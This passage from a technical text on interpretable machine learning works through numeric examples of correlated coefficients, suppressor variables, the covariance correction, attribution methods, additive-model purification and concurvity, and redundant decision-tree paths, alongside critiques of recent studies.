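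A third question is exactly how many ways of filling in the unknown features would lead to acceptance. This is equivalent to finding the probability of acceptance if each unknown feature were decided by a coin toss. It turned out to be as hard for linear classifiers as for neural networks, because an exact count has to track which of a huge number of combinations of coefficients reach the threshold for acceptance. Barceló and colleagues add that good approximations are easy to compute for linear classifiers, though not for neural networks, and that exact counts are manageable when the coefficients are small whole numbers, as they are on most scorecards.

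It is also hard to check whether a set of features is sufficient for every input, not just one. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves this even for linear classifiers. For a single input, the checker knows the values of the fixed features and only has to work out the worst values of the rest. For all inputs, the checker must rule out every combination of fixed values that would let the remaining features change the classification. With a dozen binary features, a computer can try all 4,096 inputs, but each additional feature doubles the number.

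## What coefficients mean when inputs are correlated

A coefficient describes what happens when one feature changes and the others stay the same. If two features nearly always rise and fall together, the data contain few cases where only one of them changes, so their coefficients are hard to estimate, and even accurate estimates are easy to misread.

Suppose the factory predicts delays from the queue and the number of pallets on the floor, which have a correlation of 0.95. The analyst has 100 days of records and standardises both inputs. In reality, each input adds 5 minutes to the delay per standard deviation, and everything else that affects delays adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 minutes.

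With uncorrelated features, each estimated coefficient would have a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of 5/√100 = 0.5 minutes. A correlation of r multiplies the variance of each estimate by

variance inflation factor = 1 / (1 − r²)

The queue's coefficient describes how delays change when the queue changes and the pallets do not, so only the variation in the queue that can't be predicted from the pallets helps to estimate it. That variation is 1 − r² of the queue's variance, or just under a tenth when r is 0.95. The variance inflation factor is the reciprocal of this share, about 10, and the standard error grows by the factor's square root, from 0.5 to 1.6 minutes. The factor is 1.3 when r is 0.5 and about 50 when r is 0.99.

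With more than two features, r² becomes the share of a feature's variance that the others together can predict. The problem may not show up in a table of pairwise correlations. For example, if a third feature is the sum of two independent features with equal variance, no pair has a correlation above 0.71, but any two of the three predict the other exactly, so the factor is infinite.

The errors in the two coefficients tend to cancel when added. At a correlation of 0.95, the sum of the coefficients has a standard error of only 0.5 minutes, but the standard error of their difference is 3.2 minutes. The records show clearly that days with long queues and many pallets have long delays, but give little evidence about which of the two is responsible.

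### How ridge and lasso divide the weight

If the correlation rises to 0.99, the standard error of each coefficient is 3.5 minutes. One set of records could easily give coefficients of 9 for the queue and 1 for the pallets, and another set could give the reverse. About 8 per cent of samples would give the queue a negative coefficient.

Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, which is 82 for 9 and 1 but 50 for 5 and 5, so it pulls the two coefficients together. With a penalty of λ = 0.1, it shrinks their sum by 5 per cent and their difference by 91 per cent. The first sample then gives 5.1 and 4.4, and the second gives 4.4 and 5.1.

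The lasso penalises the sum of absolute values, which is 10 for either pair, so sharing the weight doesn't reduce the penalty. For two positively correlated features with positive coefficients, it lowers both by the same amount until the smaller one reaches zero. A penalty that lowers each coefficient by 1 leaves 8 and 0 in the first sample, and 0 and 8 in the second. All four models would rank ordinary days in almost the same order, but a reader of the ridge models would conclude that the two features matter about equally, while a reader of either lasso model would conclude that one of them doesn't matter at all.

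### Large coefficients with little joint effect

Correlation also changes what accurate coefficients imply about the output. For two standardised features,

variance of output = w1² + w2² + 2 × w1 × w2 × r

With r = 0.95, the coefficients 3 and −3 give an output variance of 9 + 9 − 17.1 = 0.9, or a standard deviation of about 0.95. The coefficients 0.5 and 0.5 give a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.475 = 0.975, or a standard deviation of about 0.99. The first model's coefficients are six times as large, but its output varies slightly less because its two terms almost cancel on most days.

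Standardising doesn't help here, since both features are already on the same scale. Permutation importance exaggerates the contrast. If the models' errors are uncorrelated with the features, shuffling either feature alone adds 18 to the first model's squared error, because it breaks the pairing that made the terms cancel, but only 0.5 to the second's. Shuffling both columns together, so that each day's pair stays intact, adds 1.8 and 1.95 respectively. For strongly correlated features, a joint score is a better guide to their influence in ordinary use than two separate scores.

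The large coefficients still matter on unusual days. If the queue is one standard deviation higher than expected from the pallet count, the first model adds 3 minutes to its prediction and the second adds only half a minute. If the distributions are bell-shaped, the two standardised values differ by that much on about one day in 600, though miscounting the pallets can also cause such a gap.

### Suppressor variables

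Sometimes the cancelling is the whole point of the model. Suppose the factory wants to know how much heat a worn bearing is producing, but can only measure the temperature of the machine and that of the room. Measured as deviations from their averages,

x1 = machine temperature = bearing heat + room temperature
x2 = room temperature

Bearing heat has a variance of 1, room temperature a variance of 4, and the two are independent. The best model is x1 − x2, which recovers the bearing heat exactly.

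The coefficients, 1 and −1, rank the inputs equally. Multiplying them by the inputs' standard deviations gives 2.2 and −2, which are still close in magnitude. Yet room temperature on its own carries no information about the bearing. A model with only x2 can do no better than predict the average, for a mean squared error of 1. A model with only x1 still has an error of 0.8, because most of the variation in the machine's temperature comes from the room. Adding x2 removes the remaining error. Statisticians call a feature like x2 a suppressor variable because it is unrelated to the target but the model uses it to cancel noise in another feature.

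Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) gave an example of the same form in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. One channel of a brain recording contains a signal of interest mixed with a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and a second contains only the disturbance. They also constructed a case in which the suppressor gets the larger coefficient. Two classes differ on the first channel and have the same average on the second, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier has coefficients in the ratio 1 to 2. Its output correlates with the class at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel and 0.04 for the second. A surgeon who used the coefficients to locate a brain function might cut in the wrong place.

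### The covariance correction

Haufe and colleagues proposed a way to turn coefficients into a description of where the signal appears. A predictive model computes an output from the features. Their method reverses the direction and describes each feature in terms of the output:

feature j = a_j × output + remainder

The remainder must be uncorrelated with the output, so that a_j captures everything the two have in common linearly. Taking the covariance of both sides with the output removes the remainder and leaves

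a_j = covariance(feature j, output) / variance(output)

Because the output is a weighted sum of the features, its covariance with feature j is a weighted sum too:

covariance(feature j, output) = w1 × cov(j, 1) + w2 × cov(j, 2) + … + wn × cov(j, n)

In the bearing example, the variance of x1 is 1 + 4 = 5, the variance of x2 is 4, and their covariance is 4. The output is the bearing heat, with a variance of 1. The corrected values are therefore

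- machine temperature: (1 × 5 − 1 × 4) / 1 = 1
- room temperature: (1 × 4 − 1 × 4) / 1 = 0

The calculation assigns the suppressor a value of zero. It requires the coefficients and the features' covariances, but doesn't require running the model. If the features are uncorrelated, it only multiplies each coefficient by its feature's variance.

Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on 100 artificial datasets with 64 channels, in which they knew where the signal was. The coefficients of an unpenalised logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. A lasso penalty raised this to 0.65 and a ridge penalty to 0.76, but both penalised models still gave large coefficients to channels that contained only the disturbance. Sparsity does not prevent this, because accurate prediction may require the suppressor. The corrected values had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the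 true pattern. Brain imaging studies still use the correction, for example Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*.

The correction has drawbacks. Ordinary least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every feature, so each feature's covariance with the output equals its covariance with the target. The corrected values are therefore proportional to covariances that an analyst could compute without any model. In the simulation, these covariances recovered the pattern about as well as the corrected coefficients did. The correction also assigns importance to features that the model doesn't use. If the formula contains the queue but not the pallets, the pallets have a coefficient of zero but still get a positive corrected value, because they covary with the queue. And if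 the model extracts the signal badly, the noise left in its output will affect the corrected values.

### Which attribution methods credit suppressors

Most post-hoc methods also give suppressors credit. The table shows the results of applying several of them to the bearing model on a day when the bearing is 1 degree above average and the room is 2 degrees above average, so the machine reads 3 degrees above average. The permutation and retraining scores are instead averages over all days. The conditional Shapley values assume bell-shaped distributions.

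| Score | Machine temperature | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1 | −1 |
| Permutation importance, squared error | 10 | 8 |
| Extra error after retraining without the feature | 1 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value, independent replacement | 3 | −2 |
| Shapley value, conditional replacement | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Covariance correction | 1 | 0 |

Conditional replacement reduces the credit for room temperature but does not remove it, because room temperature becomes informative once the machine's temperature is known. If the machine is 3 degrees above average, the bearing accounts for 1 degree when the room is 2 degrees above average, and for 4 degrees when the room is 1 degree below average. In Ewald and colleagues' terms, a suppressor is associated with the target conditionally but not unconditionally.

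*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derived such results for a classification problem with two features. Whenever the noise in the features was correlated, gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, permutation importance and both kinds of SHAP value assigned importance to the suppressor. So did counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse a decision. If an alarm sounds whenever the bearing model's output is above zero, the smallest change that would silence it on the day in the table is to lower the machine reading and raise the room reading by half a degree each, even though warming the room would not repair the bearing.

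The covariance correction gave the suppressor zero. So did two methods based on the average output among cases with the same feature value, and a version of the Shapley value that divides up the model's explained variance. All four use the correlations in the data, but that isn't enough to guarantee a zero, since conditional SHAP also uses them and still credits the suppressor.

An experiment with larger inputs gave a similar result. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, generated 100 datasets of 1,000 small images at each of five signal strengths. The signal appeared in two corners of each image, and a disturbance unrelated to the class appeared in one of those corners and in a third. They trained linear classifiers, applied more than a dozen attribution methods, and measured how often a pixel with signal scored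 higher than one without. Guessing would give 0.5. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6, even at the signal strength where the classifiers were almost perfect. SHAP did moderately well, and the covariance correction came close to 1.

These results depend on how a correct answer is defined. Wilming and colleagues counted a pixel as important only if it was statistically associated with the class, so a method that correctly reported the classifier's use of a suppressor was scored lower for it. The experiment shows that such methods are unreliable for finding associations, but not that they describe the classifier wrongly. It is also unclear how often suppressors cause problems in practice, and Wilming and colleagues say this may vary considerably between fields.

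### Removing the credit in non-linear models

The covariance correction requires one set of coefficients for the whole model, which a non-linear model does not have. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, apply it locally instead, in a method called PatternLocal:

1. Fit a linear surrogate to the model around the case to be explained, for example with LIME.
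2. Take real training cases and give more weight to those near the case.
3. Compute the weighted covariance of each feature with the surrogate's output, and divide by the output's weighted variance plus a small penalty.

The paper illustrates this with two independent signals, s1 and s2, and a disturbance d. The features are x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, and the target is positive when s1 and s2 have the same sign. A perfect model uses the sign of (x1 − x3) × (x2 + x3), which equals s1 × s2. When s1 = 2 and s2 = 1, the gradient of this product is 1 for x1, 2 for x2 and 1 for x3, so the suppressor x3 gets as much credit as x1. But the covariance of x3 with the surrogate's output is the variance of d times (1 − 2 + 1), which is zero. The corrected values for x1, x2 and x3 are in the ratio 1:2:0.

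This derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. Within a very small neighbourhood, the weighting would make the features vary almost independently, and the correction would barely change the surrogate's coefficients. The correction's effect therefore depends heavily on the size of the neighbourhood. Gjølbye and colleagues chose that size, along with the penalty, by comparing explanations with the known right answers on a validation set, but an analyst with real data doesn't have those answers.

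With this tuning, PatternLocal did better than the other attribution methods on artificial images with non-linear patterns, but simple edge detectors did as well or better when the shapes could move and rotate against correlated noise. Results were mixed on brain scans with artificial lesions. On a measure of the distance between the highlighted areas and the lesions, where lower is better, PatternLocal scored 0.166, LIME 0.171 and integrated gradients 0.101. Counting only the most strongly highlighted regions changed the scores to 0.102, 0.196 and 0.166. Even then, 83 per cent of PatternLocal's importance fell outside the lesions. Integrated gradients averaged 54 per cent, though its results varied far more from scan to scan.

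### Fidelity to the model or to the data

A good reply to the complaint that coefficients credit suppressors is that the model's output depends on them. In the bearing model, raising x2 from 2 to 3 while x1 stays at 3 lowers the output from 1 to 0, as the coefficient of −1 implies. If the room thermometer sticks at its average value, the output becomes the machine's temperature alone, and the mean squared error rises from 0 to 4, four times the error of always guessing the average. An engineer who used the corrected value of zero to decide which thermometer could go without maintenance would make a serious mistake.

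Changing the room temperature, however, has a different effect from changing only the reading. If someone turns up the heating, both temperatures rise by the same amount and the output stays the same. In ordinary use the output is therefore independent of room temperature, even though the formula depends on x2. For this reason Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a property of the world from the number someone feeds into a program, and the coefficient correctly describes the effect of the number.

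On the data side of the dispute, Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should give a feature nonzero importance only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. They argue that people already assume this when they use explanations to make discoveries, check a model against expert knowledge or choose what to change in the world. A doctor who sees high importance for a variable known to be unrelated to a disease may wrongly conclude that the model is faulty. The 2026 paper extends the criticism to models that people consider readable, because the best linear model in these examples gives the suppressor a nonzero weight.

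This condition is too strict to be a general definition of importance. It would rule out the two coin tosses in the earlier example, which predict the target only in combination. It would also rule out x1 and x2 in the PatternLocal example, which the method is supposed to highlight. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that non-linear problems need other definitions.

A medical example from Haufe and colleagues shows why an analyst may need both the coefficient and the covariance-corrected value. A blood marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, while the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so sex gets a nonzero coefficient. A clinician who concludes from this coefficient that sex is a risk factor is wrong, and the covariance correction would prevent the mistake. An auditor checking whether sex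 affects the score needs the original coefficient, which shows that two patients with the same marker reading can get different scores because of their sex. Haufe and colleagues caution that high importance for a protected attribute may only mean that the model is removing variation related to it from other features. That may justify the model's design, but the score still depends on the attribute.

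So the coefficient measures how the output changes when one input changes and the rest do not, while the corrected value shows how the feature on its own relates to the output. To find features that both affect the model and carry information about the target, Wilming and colleagues suggest taking only those that pass both tests.

### Equally accurate models that rank features differently

A coefficient can describe its own model accurately but be misleading about other models of the same data. At a correlation of 0.99, the delay model with coefficients of 9 and 1 and the one with coefficients of 1 and 9 both have a mean squared error of about 25.3, compared with 25 for the true coefficients. No reasonable amount of test data would distinguish the two models, yet they rank the queue and the pallets in opposite orders. For this situation, Fisher and colleagues recommend reporting the range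 of a feature's importance over all nearly optimal models.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often different kinds of model disagree in this way. The study used 24 datasets, including medical, credit and criminal justice records. For each dataset and each of three random seeds, it trained four models that combine many decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest) and a logistic regression, all with default settings. It then kept the test cases for which all five models predicted the same class, about 68 per cent on average, and computed SHAP values for every model. Comparing the feature rankings of each of the ten pairs of models in each case gave 93,510 comparisons.

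The study measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.57 overall, 0.68 between two tree-based models, and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. In 35.4 per cent of comparisons it was below 0.5, which the study counts as substantial disagreement. In an analysis of 20 of the datasets, 76.8 per cent of pairs differed in at least one of their three highest-ranked features, and 8 per cent had none of the three in common.

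The study compares SHAP rankings, not coefficients, and its models are less alike than the term "prediction-equivalent" suggests. Two models count as equivalent on a case if they choose the same class, even if one gives it a probability of 51 per cent and the other 99. Average accuracy was 79 per cent for the logistic regression and 82 to 83 per cent for the tree-based models. The models are different functions, so their correct Shapley values should often differ. The disagreement between their rankings is not evidence that SHAP described any of them wrongly, and it can't show which features matter in the world.

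Thackshanaramana attributes the gap between trees and linear models to the type of model, and argues that it will persist with more data if the real relationship contains interactions, which a linear model can't represent. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The 93,510 comparisons come from only 9,351 cases, ten from each. In a control experiment, XGBoost models trained on the same data with different seeds agreed perfectly, but XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so changing the seed probably produced the same model. Neural networks of one type agreed with each other only slightly more (0.55) than with trees or linear models (0.51).

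The choice of explanation method may also account for part of the gap. The study used one SHAP estimator for the trees and another for the logistic regression. With LIME applied to all the models on five datasets, the gap in average agreement fell from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana attributes the drop to LIME's linear surrogates, which make different models look more alike. The experiments did not vary the correlation between features, so they cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from near-duplicates like the queue and the pallets.

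For 200 people in a census dataset, XGBoost and logistic regression predicted the same income class, but their top three features differed in 99.5 per cent of cases. XGBoost's were typically marital status, family relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were years of education, sex and age. Whatever the cause of these differences, an auditor checking for sex discrimination would have to examine the model that makes the decisions, because an explanation of another model with the same predictions could leave sex out of the top three.

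## Additive models: reading curves and interaction terms

A linear model gives each feature a single coefficient, so it cannot describe a queue that causes no delay until 40 jobs are waiting. A generalised additive model can. It replaces each coefficient with a shape function, a curve that turns the feature's value into an amount to add to the output:

output = constant + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn)

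For a yes-or-no target, the output is usually the log-odds. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

The curves can come from many kinds of training. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, give each feature its own small neural network. Because each network has only one input, an analyst can plot its output over that input's whole range. The plot shows everything the network does, even though nobody can interpret its parameters.

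The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds its curves from decision trees. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes how the training algorithm fits a small tree to one feature, adds the result to that feature's curve, and moves on to the next feature. The algorithm cycles through all the features many times, and each new tree corrects some of the error left by the sum so far. Because each tree uses only one feature, the curves are step functions that a person can plot one at a time. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), which applies an EBM to ground movement, reports that the software also shifts each curve so that it averages zero over the training data.

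Suppose an EBM for the factory's delays has a constant of 40 minutes and these two curves:

| Feature | Value | Share of days | Minutes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue length | Under 20 jobs | 20% | −6 |
| | 20 to 39 jobs | 60% | −2 |
| | 40 jobs or more | 20% | +12 |
| Busy share | Under 0.6 | 80% | −1 |
| | 0.6 or more | 20% | +4 |

On a day with a busy share of 0.9 and 32 waiting jobs, the busy share contributes 4 minutes and the queue −2, so the model predicts 40 + 4 − 2 = 42 minutes. Each curve averages zero, so the constant, 40, is the average prediction, and each contribution is the difference between the feature's effect that day and its average effect. As in a linear model, these contributions are the Shapley values with independent replacement.

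The EBM software scores each feature's overall importance by its mean absolute contribution. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) writes this as the sum of the step heights, ignoring sign, each weighted by the share of cases on that step. The queue scores 0.2 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4.8 minutes, and the busy share scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 minutes. Some other software uses the variance of the curve, as *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) reports. The variance is 38.4 for the queue and 4 for the busy share, so the queue's score is almost ten times as large by this measure, compared with three times by the first. Neither score has a sign, but the curve shows the direction of the effect and the value at which it starts.

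Additive models can also classify text. Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*, used a language model to work out a coefficient for every short phrase in a collection. The finished model is a dictionary of these phrases and their coefficients, and it classifies a film review by adding up the coefficients of the phrases in it. On four tasks it was 4 to 6 percentage points less accurate than a fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018. A reader can see how much each phrase adds, but not why the language model led to that coefficient.

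### The same predictions with different main effects

A sum of single-feature curves, which statisticians call main effects, can't represent a feature whose effect depends on another feature. Many additive models therefore include interaction terms, each a table or heat map for a pair of features. With 37 features there are 666 pairs, so the software usually keeps only the most useful ones. Each interaction term adds a line to the list of contributions for a prediction.

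Interaction terms also make the list ambiguous. Suppose a rush order takes 12 minutes longer than usual if a machine is under repair, repairs and rush orders otherwise make no difference, and all four combinations are equally common. The table shows two ways to write this function as the sum of a constant, a main effect of repair, a main effect of a rush order, and an interaction term.

| Machine under repair | Rush order | Extra delay | Version A | Version B |
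|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 3 + 0 + 0 − 3 | 3 − 6 − 6 + 9 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 3 + 0 + 0 − 3 | 3 − 6 + 6 − 3 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 3 + 0 + 0 − 3 | 3 + 6 − 6 − 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 12 | 3 + 0 + 0 + 9 | 3 + 6 + 6 − 3 |

A reader of the main effects in version A will conclude that neither feature matters on its own. In version B, each feature appears to add 12 minutes, the difference between −6 and +6. The mean absolute contribution of each main effect is 0 in A and 6 in B, and the interaction's is 4.5 in both. No test on data could favour one version over the other, because they give the same prediction for every order.

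Every term in both versions averages zero, so centring the terms does not rule out either version. Even the direction of an effect can change. *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of x1 + x2 + x1x2, which equals −x1 + x2 + x1(x2 + 2). The main effect of x1 slopes upwards in the first form and downwards in the second.

### Purification

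The usual remedy is to move everything that a single feature can explain out of the interaction term. Statisticians call the result the functional ANOVA decomposition, and Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, call the process purification. For a table with one feature in the rows and another in the columns, their algorithm works as follows:

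1. Subtract each row's average from the row, and add it to the main effect of the row's feature at that value.
2. Do the same for the columns.
3. Repeat until every row and column averages zero.
4. Move the average of each main effect into the constant.

In version A, the interaction row for "no repair" contains −3 and −3, and the row for "repair" contains −3 and 9. The row averages, −3 and 3, become the main effect of repair. Subtracting them leaves rows of 0, 0 and −6, 6. The column averages are now also −3 and 3, and these become the main effect of a rush order. Subtracting these leaves an interaction of +3 when the two answers are the same and −3 when they differ. Version B gives the same terms.

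If either a repair or a rush order were enough to cause the 12-minute delay, the purified main effects would still be −3 and +3, and the interaction would only change sign. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that "both are needed" and "either is enough" are the same kind of interaction with different main effects or constants added. In a model of Californian house prices, the unpurified term for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this anomaly.

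EBMs need less purification than most models because training fits the main effects first and then fits interactions only to the remaining error, but purification can still change their curves. In an EBM that predicted deaths in intensive care, Lengerich and colleagues found that purification hardly changed the curve for age but considerably changed the one for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that appeared in many interactions.

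The purified terms are unique only for a given distribution of inputs, because the distribution determines the averages. Suppose the model stays the same, but repairs happen on one day in ten instead of every other day, independently of rush orders, which are still half of all orders. A repair still adds 6 minutes on average, but a rush order now adds only 1.2, since it rarely coincides with a repair. The mean absolute contributions of the main effects fall from 3 each to 1.08 for repairs and 0.6 for rush orders.

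The choice of distribution is harder when features are correlated. Lengerich and colleagues consider the true joint distribution the right one, but an analyst has to estimate it from limited data. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) offers a way to compute the decomposition for tree-based models directly from a sample. *SCAN* (2026), which presents another neural additive model, instead combines the features' separate distributions as though the features were independent. Shapley values involve much the same choice, between conditional and independent replacement.

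Park and colleagues note that under the independent option, a feature's Shapley value is its purified main effect plus half of each of its pairwise interactions. When all four combinations are equally common, each feature's Shapley value for a rush order during a repair is 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 minutes. Shapley values depend only on the predictions, so they are the same for versions A and B, but they don't show how much of the 4.5 minutes comes from the interaction.

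Park and colleagues also measured what happens without such a constraint. They generated data from three known formulas, trained neural additive models with interactions, and checked how often a term in the true formula got a higher importance score than a term that was not in it. A standard neural additive model scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on the three formulas, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Their own model, which enforces the required zero average on every term during training, scored between 0.94 and 1.

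### Concurvity

Purification separates main effects from interactions, but it doesn't determine how to split an effect between features whose main effects can produce nearly the same predictions. Concurvity, the counterpart of collinearity for curves, occurs when a curve of one feature nearly equals a sum of curves of other features. One can then add a multiple of that curve to the first feature's main effect and subtract the same multiple of the other curves from theirs, with almost no effect on the predictions.

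Features can have this problem even if their correlation is zero. Suppose the factory's temperature varies symmetrically around 20 degrees, and its energy use for heating and cooling is proportional to the squared difference from 20. Temperature and energy use are then uncorrelated. But if orders run late in both hot and cold weather, a model can fit the delays with a U-shaped curve for temperature and a flat one for energy, or with a flat curve for temperature and a rising line for energy. A variance inflation factor would not detect this, because it only measures linear relationships.

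Zhang and colleagues give an example with seven features, of which only X1, X5 and X6 directly affect the target. X5 is roughly the square of X3. Neural additive models had a typical error of 0.528 when trained on X1, X5 and X6, and 0.539 when trained on X1, X3 and X6, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. Anyone who saw only the second model would reasonably think that X3 directly affects the target.

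*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) proposed penalising correlation between the curves during training. This can make the fitted curves more stable, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the penalised model picks arbitrarily between two identical features. In a test with two features with a correlation of 0.9, they found that the penalty reduced the correlation between the curves, but the curves remained non-linearly dependent.

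### How much the curves of accurate models differ

Chang and colleagues trained additive models with nine algorithms on ten datasets. Four of the algorithms had average AUCs within 0.2 percentage points of each other: EBMs, another tree-based method, splines (smoothly joined polynomial pieces), and the fused lasso, which penalises steps in the curve. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

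Their curves could still contradict each other. On records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, a variant of the EBM that updates the most useful feature at each step showed almost no effect of race on the predicted risk of reoffending, while the spline model showed a large one. Their AUCs were 74.5 and 74.3 per cent. The fused lasso gave a flat curve for length of stay, while the spline's rose steeply. An auditor who saw only the EBM variant's curves might conclude that race made no difference in these data, when training had assigned its effect to correlated features. Chang and colleagues also found that this variant's loss was 6 per cent higher than the ordinary EBM's for Asian defendants, but there were only 31 of them.

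The smoothness of a model's curves also affects what a reader can see in them. In intensive-care data, the EBM's curve for a measure of oxygen in the blood had a sharp drop in risk at 332. Doctors often didn't take this measurement for healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, 332. The problem was visible in the EBM's curve, whereas the spline smoothed the drop into a distortion over a wide range. But tree-based curves can contain jumps that aren't real. When Chang and colleagues generated outcomes from a smooth spline, the EBM still produced abrupt steps.

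One way to check a jump is to see whether other good models have it. With the steps fixed, Zhong and colleagues approximated the set of additive models whose loss was within 1 per cent of the best, and drew 10,000 models from it. Of these, 7,012 had a downward jump at about 330 for the same blood-oxygen feature, and some of the others had an upward one. The step contained only about one case in 8,000, so its height hardly affected the loss. That seems too few cases to be the patients with filled-in values, so this jump may have a different cause from the jump Chang and colleagues explained.

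Some readings pass this check. In a diabetes dataset, Zhong and colleagues found that glucose was the most important feature throughout the set of good models, including the one that relied on it least. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) offers a check that takes less computation, a form of EBM training that supports statistical inference without refitting the model on many resampled datasets. This inference addresses chance variation in the data, but it would not resolve the disagreement between splines and the fused lasso.

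### Deleting the sex terms from a heart-attack model

Since an additive model is a list of separate terms, people can edit it as well as read it. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) tried editing an EBM trained to recognise which of 442,067 respondents to a US health survey had ever had a heart attack. They set one threshold for everyone, aiming to detect at least 85 per cent of cases. The model detected about 75 per cent of the women's heart attacks and 89 per cent of the men's. Over five random splits of the data, the gap averaged 12.8 percentage points.

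To see how the model used sex, Bin Tareaf and colleagues ranked its interaction terms by importance and drew them as a network. Sex was linked to age, general health and smoking, so the effect of sex on the score depends on all three. To find that effect for one person, a reader changes the answer for sex, keeps the other answers the same, and adds up the resulting changes in the main effect of sex and in each of its interactions. This total is the difference between two predictions, so purification cannot alter it.

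They then edited the model in several ways. Specificity is the share of people without a heart attack whom the model correctly clears.

| Edit | Detection gap | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.128 | 0.679 |
| Halve the main effect of sex and its interactions | 0.041 | 0.670 |
| Delete them | 0.043 | 0.648 |
| Edit them and add a separate constant for each sex | 0.010 | 0.664 |

After the deletion, a man and a woman who give the same answers to the other questions get the same score, so the remaining gap of 0.043 must come from differences in those answers between men and women who have had heart attacks. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the gap to "proxy pathways" and point to sex's interactions with age, health and smoking. But the edit deleted those interactions, so they can't be responsible. To find which features are responsible, one could average each remaining term separately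 for the men and the women who had heart attacks, then compare the averages.

The gap may also have changed direction, which the table would not show because it lists all gaps as positive numbers. Halving the sex terms reduced the gap by 0.087, and another reduction of that size would take it from 0.041 to −0.046. The gap in false alarms follows the same pattern, going from 0.141 to 0.042 and then to 0.064. The most likely explanation is that the edited model detects women's heart attacks more often than men's. If so, the other features favour the detection of women, and the sex terms had more than cancelled this out. That would contradict the study's conclusion that proxies account for most of the original disparity.

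Adding a constant for each sex nearly closed the gap, but this is equivalent to giving men and women different thresholds. Separate thresholds on the unedited model did about as well, leaving a gap of 0.013. Both methods widened the difference between men and women in the share of flagged people who had had a heart attack, from 0.038 to 0.070.

The result of deleting a feature's terms also depends on how the model divides its predictions among its terms. Deleting the repair terms from version A of the factory model leaves a prediction of 3 minutes for every order. Deleting them from version B leaves 9 minutes for rush orders and −3 for ordinary orders, although the two versions made identical predictions before the edit. After purification, the same deletion leaves the correct averages, 6 minutes for rush orders and 0 for ordinary orders. An analyst who wants to remove one feature without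 disturbing the effects of others should therefore purify the model first.

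## Reading decision trees and rule lists

A decision tree may use only a few of its features for a given prediction, whereas an additive model adds a contribution from every feature. Prediction starts with a test at the root, such as whether more than 40 jobs are waiting. Each answer determines which branch to follow to the next test, until the path ends at a leaf, which contains the prediction. Anyone can trace this path on paper, and the tests along it look like the reasons for the prediction.

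This reading is partly correct, because the features on an input's path are a sufficient set. Each input follows exactly one path, and every input with the same results on that path's tests reaches the same leaf, whatever the values of its other features. This guarantee follows from the tree's structure alone and requires no data or reference value.

Some of the tests on a path may be unnecessary, however. A tree has to sort all possible cases, so the path for one case can include tests that matter only for others. A test is redundant if the remaining tests on the path still guarantee the prediction without it.

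### Paths that are longer than necessary

Suppose an alarm should sound whenever at least one of m = 10 machines has a fault, so the target function is x1 or x2 or … or xm. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that every decision tree that computes this function exactly has a path with m tests, even though the value of one feature on that path is enough to determine the output.

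The proof starts at the root of the tree. Whichever machine the tree tests first, a fault there guarantees the alarm, so that branch ends in a leaf. If that machine is working, the alarm depends on whether any of the other nine has a fault. This is the same problem with one machine fewer, so the tree must test another machine, and so on down to the tenth. If only the tenth machine tested has a fault, the path contains nine "no fault" results and one "fault" result, which alone guarantees the alarm.

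The argument holds for any order of tests, so neither a better training algorithm nor a smaller tree can remove the nine redundant tests. A reader who treated every test on the path as a reason for the alarm would conclude that nine working machines helped set it off.

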